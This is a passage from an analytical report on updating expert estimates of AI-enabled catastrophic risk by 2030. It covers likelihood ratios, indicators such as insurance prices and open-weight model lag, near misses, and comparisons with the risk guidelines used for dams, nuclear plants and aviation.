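Multiplying ratios gives the wrong estimate when two observations have the same cause. For example, open-weight models catching up and AI finding more software flaws may both result from faster AI progress. Applying a ratio of 1.5 for each would raise the estimate from 12 percent to 23 percent, but if the second observation adds no new information, the estimate should rise only to 17 percent.

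### What quiet time shows

If no catastrophe happens, the risk by September 2030 falls because less time is left, even if the world is no safer. By the end of December 2026, 15 of the survey's 60 months will have passed. If the danger is the same every month, the remaining risk will then be 1 − 0.88^(45/60), or about 9.1 percent. On that assumption, the estimate dropped below ten percent in August 2026.

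Insurers often simplify by assuming that disasters arrive at a constant average rate. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from such a model in *Dark Speculation*, with each disaster doing a random amount of damage. But they warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, since the worst harms from AI may be ones nobody has seen or imagined. If AI makes attacks easier every year, most of the danger comes late, so early years without a disaster should lower the estimate only slightly.

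| Assumption | Risk by September 2030 | Risk over the five years from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant danger | 9.1% | 12% |
| Danger doubles every year | 11.5% | 26% |

In the last column, the five-year window moves forward with the calendar. If the danger is constant, the estimate in that column never falls. The drop to 9.1 percent comes entirely from the survey's fixed end date, so it gives a government planning for the next five years no reason to expect less danger.

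A period without a major attack is also weak evidence about how dangerous the world was to begin with. In the GovAI survey on computer worms, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 at about 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 5 percent. If the year ends without such a worm, the likelihood ratio for the experts' estimate over the superforecasters' is 0.88/0.95, or about 0.93, which only slightly favors the superforecasters.

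### What to watch

The ratios below are rough judgements about how much each observation should move the whole 12 percent, taken one at a time.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | 12% becomes | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models: 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 1.2 | 14% | Whether anyone wants to attack, or how much AI helps trained scientists |
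| The same repeat finds no gain | 0.95 | 11.5% | Whether the next models will help |
| One AI-enabled attack costs over $10 billion | 2–3 | 21–29% | Whether it would have failed without AI, or could have grown tenfold |
| Hospitals and small firms halve the time from discovery to repair of flaws | 0.8 | 10% | Whether anyone has fixed the few flaws that could spread harm most widely |
| Audits find that nearly all DNA suppliers stop test orders | 0.95 | 11.5% | Whether anyone investigates refused buyers; anything about states or cyberattacks |
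| Open-weight lag on hacking exceeds a year | 0.85 | 10% | Whether thieves already have the closed models |
| Open-weight lag on hacking falls below a month | 1.15 | 14% | Whether attackers can turn test scores into damage |
| Cyber insurance prices double | 1.2 | 14% | Whether insurers fear one disaster or many small claims |
| A new survey splits the category and names the mitigations | Replaces the starting figure | Could go either way | Whether the experts are right |

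Most of the ratios are close to 1 because each observation concerns only one part of a very broad category. The laboratory trial, for example, concerns only biological weapons. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they would expect the risk from these weapons to roughly double after a fivefold gain. If biological weapons account for 2 of the 12 percentage points, even that doubling would raise the total only to about 14 percent.

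A repeat of the same size, with about 76 people in each group, would detect a gain from 5 to 25 percent as statistically significant about nine times in ten. It would almost always miss a gain from 5 percent to the 7 percent that the median forecaster expects for 2026. It would therefore probably find no significant difference whether or not AI had begun to help a little.

Results also depend on who takes part, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against extrapolating from a single group of users. Lone attackers mainly gain information and help with problems, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to make more of the same advice. Insiders can bypass checks entirely. States may gain less in relative terms, but a modest improvement could matter more when they already have specialists and advanced laboratories. The review recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting,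 practical work and recovery from failure separately. Separate results would be a better guide to the next model's effects than one overall success rate.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) link indicators to cyberattack risk with a model much like SaferAI's, but they also adjust the result for how openly the developer releases the AI. In their model, faster repair lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and a shorter open-weight lag gives more people access to strong AI. They describe their cyber numbers as illustrative and found the biological evidence too thin to support a number.

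The lag can also mislead because it is a relative measure. If closed and open-weight models improve at the same speed, the lag stays constant while attackers' tools get much better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar problem when developers judge a new model only by how much it adds to existing risk. Each step looks small, so the rising total goes unnoticed. Anyone tracking the lag should therefore also test the best open-weight model on a fixed set of tasks.

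Insurance prices are an appealing indicator because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. In October 2026 prices were still falling, even though JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said AI had raised cyber risk tenfold (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). One insurance executive, Jim Williamson, thinks that the media exaggerate the threat and that defenders have the advantage (Sclafane, 2026, *Mythos Myths*).

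Other evidence from the same market is less reassuring. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that insurers are paying out a rising share of premiums in claims, so prices may not fall much further. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that cyber losses could also lead to claims on property policies that weren't priced to cover them. In any case, a typical cyber policy lasts a year, caps the insurer's payout and excludes war. Its price depends mostly on ordinary claims and competition between insurers, and very little on the chance of a $100 billion attack by 2030.

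Carpenter and colleagues suggest a more direct way to use insurers' skills. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and underwriters would independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government has already asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radiological car bomb in Atlanta. Asking underwriters about a $100 billion AI-enabled attack would give a probability for the event that existing forecasts mostly leave out, though the estimate would still be a judgement.

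A better survey might change the estimate more than any of these. Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the survey as AI develops, examining the most important categories in more detail, and running a separate Delphi study on which mitigations work. They also suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. If a new panel gave cyberattacks 4 percent, biological weapons 1 percent and other weapons 1 percent after named mitigations, there would be little reason to keep using 12 percent. The new figures would still be opinions, but people could check whether governments had adopted the measures the experts had in mind.

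### Whether 2026 should change a 2025 estimate

Evidence should change an estimate only if the forecaster didn't already expect it. The experts knew in 2025 that AI would improve, and one panelist expected agents to overcome any present-day security challenge by 2030. The hacking models of 2026 were roughly on schedule for that panelist, but they are a reason for someone who expected them in 2028 to raise their estimate.

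Most of the surprises in cybersecurity raise the estimate. AI beat forecasters' expectations on hacking tasks in 2025, and anyone can now download a model that matches Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. The change for biological weapons is smaller and less certain, because nobody has yet shown that newer models' better advice helps novices in the laboratory.

New defences lower the estimate less than they seem to, because the 12 percent estimate is already conditional on pragmatic mitigations. The experts may have pictured measures such as stricter DNA screening and early access for defenders. If so, adopting these measures makes that scenario more likely but no safer. This should lower a forecast of what will actually happen, but the 12 percent should fall only if a defence works better than the experts assumed. AI's success at finding flaws in Firefox may be one example, though repairs elsewhere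 have lagged behind.

After 15 quiet months the estimate falls to 9.1 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 would return it to ten percent, and a ratio of about 1.36 would return it to 12. The advances in hacking probably justify a ratio in that range or a little above it, because cyberattacks are the most plausible source of most of the panel's risk. A person who trusted the panel in 2025 should therefore still be at or slightly above ten percent. This calculation does not help someone who thought 12 percent was too high in the first place.

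### Near misses and secret evidence

Catastrophes are too rare to count, but near misses may be common enough to inform the estimate. If investigators found one serious near miss a year, and one in 20 such events would end in catastrophe, the risk over the 45 months to September 2030 would be about 17 percent. If only one in 200 would, the risk would be about 2 percent. Investigators would spend most of their effort judging how close each event came to catastrophe, which requires finding out why it stopped.

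A failed attack is partly good news if defenders noticed it and switched to backups, but not if it failed through luck, like the power cut that saved Maersk's network records. Public accounts often leave out why an attack failed, since victims prefer not to describe their defences. Even dam engineers have trouble assessing near misses. In 2022, the US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* began to cover incidents short of a dam failure, but the bureau had no numerical criteria for judging them.

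Some of the most important evidence is secret. Governments may know of plots that police stopped, and AI companies see test results that they don't publish. If a foiled plot stays secret, outsiders can't tell that month from one with no plots. The lack of known incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the arithmetic suggests, though this doesn't show that there were any plots.

Outsiders can learn about the risk from how informed people act. Suppose officials would urge banks to replace their encryption quickly in 50 percent of cases where they knew of a serious weakness, and in 10 percent of cases where they were only being careful. The warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 for a serious weakness. Its ratio for a catastrophe would be much smaller, because banks might replace the encryption in time. Actions that take substantial money or effort are better evidence than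 speeches, since officials and companies can have other reasons to sound worried or calm.

### What turns on ten percent

Saeri and colleagues cite the Bureau of Reclamation's dam guidelines to support calling a ten percent risk intolerable. The limits in such guidelines are far below ten percent. The nuclear and aviation figures come from Ziosi and colleagues.

| Field | Event | Guideline or limit |
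|---|---|---|
| US dams | Failure that could kill up to 10 people | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| US dams | Failure that could kill 100 people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| US dams | Failure that could kill 1,000 people or more | 1 in a million a year |
| UK nuclear industry | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

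The panel's estimate of 12 percent over five years is about 1 in 40 a year. An estimate of 5 percent over the same period would be about 1 in 100 a year, still ten thousand times the guideline for the deadliest dams. An estimate of half a percent over five years, counting only attacks that kill more than a million people, would be a thousand times the guideline.

The limits tighten as deaths rise because people react more strongly to one large disaster than to many small ones. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) gives the example of American roads, where more than 100 people may die in a day without most people hearing of it. A single airliner crash that killed as many would be international news.

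The comparison with dams has limits, though, because each guideline applies to one dam, while the panel was judging a technology used all over the world. The bureau has 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do significant or serious harm. If every one could kill thousands and had exactly a 1 in a million chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one would fail that year would be about 1 in 2,800. The panel's figure is still 70 times higher.

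A second objection is that the bureau wrote the guidelines for its own dams and makes no broader claim about how much risk society should accept. It also says that exceeding a guideline does not by itself justify action, because the estimates are inexact. When confidence in an estimate is low, it advises trying to understand the risk better first. Dam engineers can check their estimates against past failures, which occurred at a rate of roughly 1.4 per 10,000 dam-years in one study. No comparable failure record exists for AI catastrophes, so the bureau's approach would be to treat 12 percent as an uncertain estimate and support better surveys and trials alongside cheap precautions.

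HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, offers a more useful way to decide. It divides risks into three bands. Companies must reduce intolerable risks almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit. Broadly acceptable risks need little more than established good practice.

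The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, cutting the chance of a million deaths by one percentage point is worth £16.5 billion, whether the chance falls from 12 percent to 11 or from 6 to 5. A measure that achieved this for £1 billion would be well worth its cost on either side of the ten percent line.

The rules for AI don't use ten percent either. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, which is a hundredth of the survey's financial threshold. Most companies' safety policies list the AI capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current thresholds for intolerable risk as largely qualitative or based on capabilities,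 so even a perfect estimate of 9 or 12 percent would not show whether a company had crossed one.

RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss forecasts of human-level AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They advise governments to plan for grave events even when they seem unlikely, as governments already do for another attack like that of 11 September 2001. They also recommend agreeing in advance on which observable developments should prompt a plan to be reconsidered. They point out that a probability alone gives decision-makers little information about whether a given action would change it. It would be more useful to ask forecasters how far the risk would fall if Congress required every DNA supplier to screen orders by 2028, or if governments paid for hospitals to keep offline backups.
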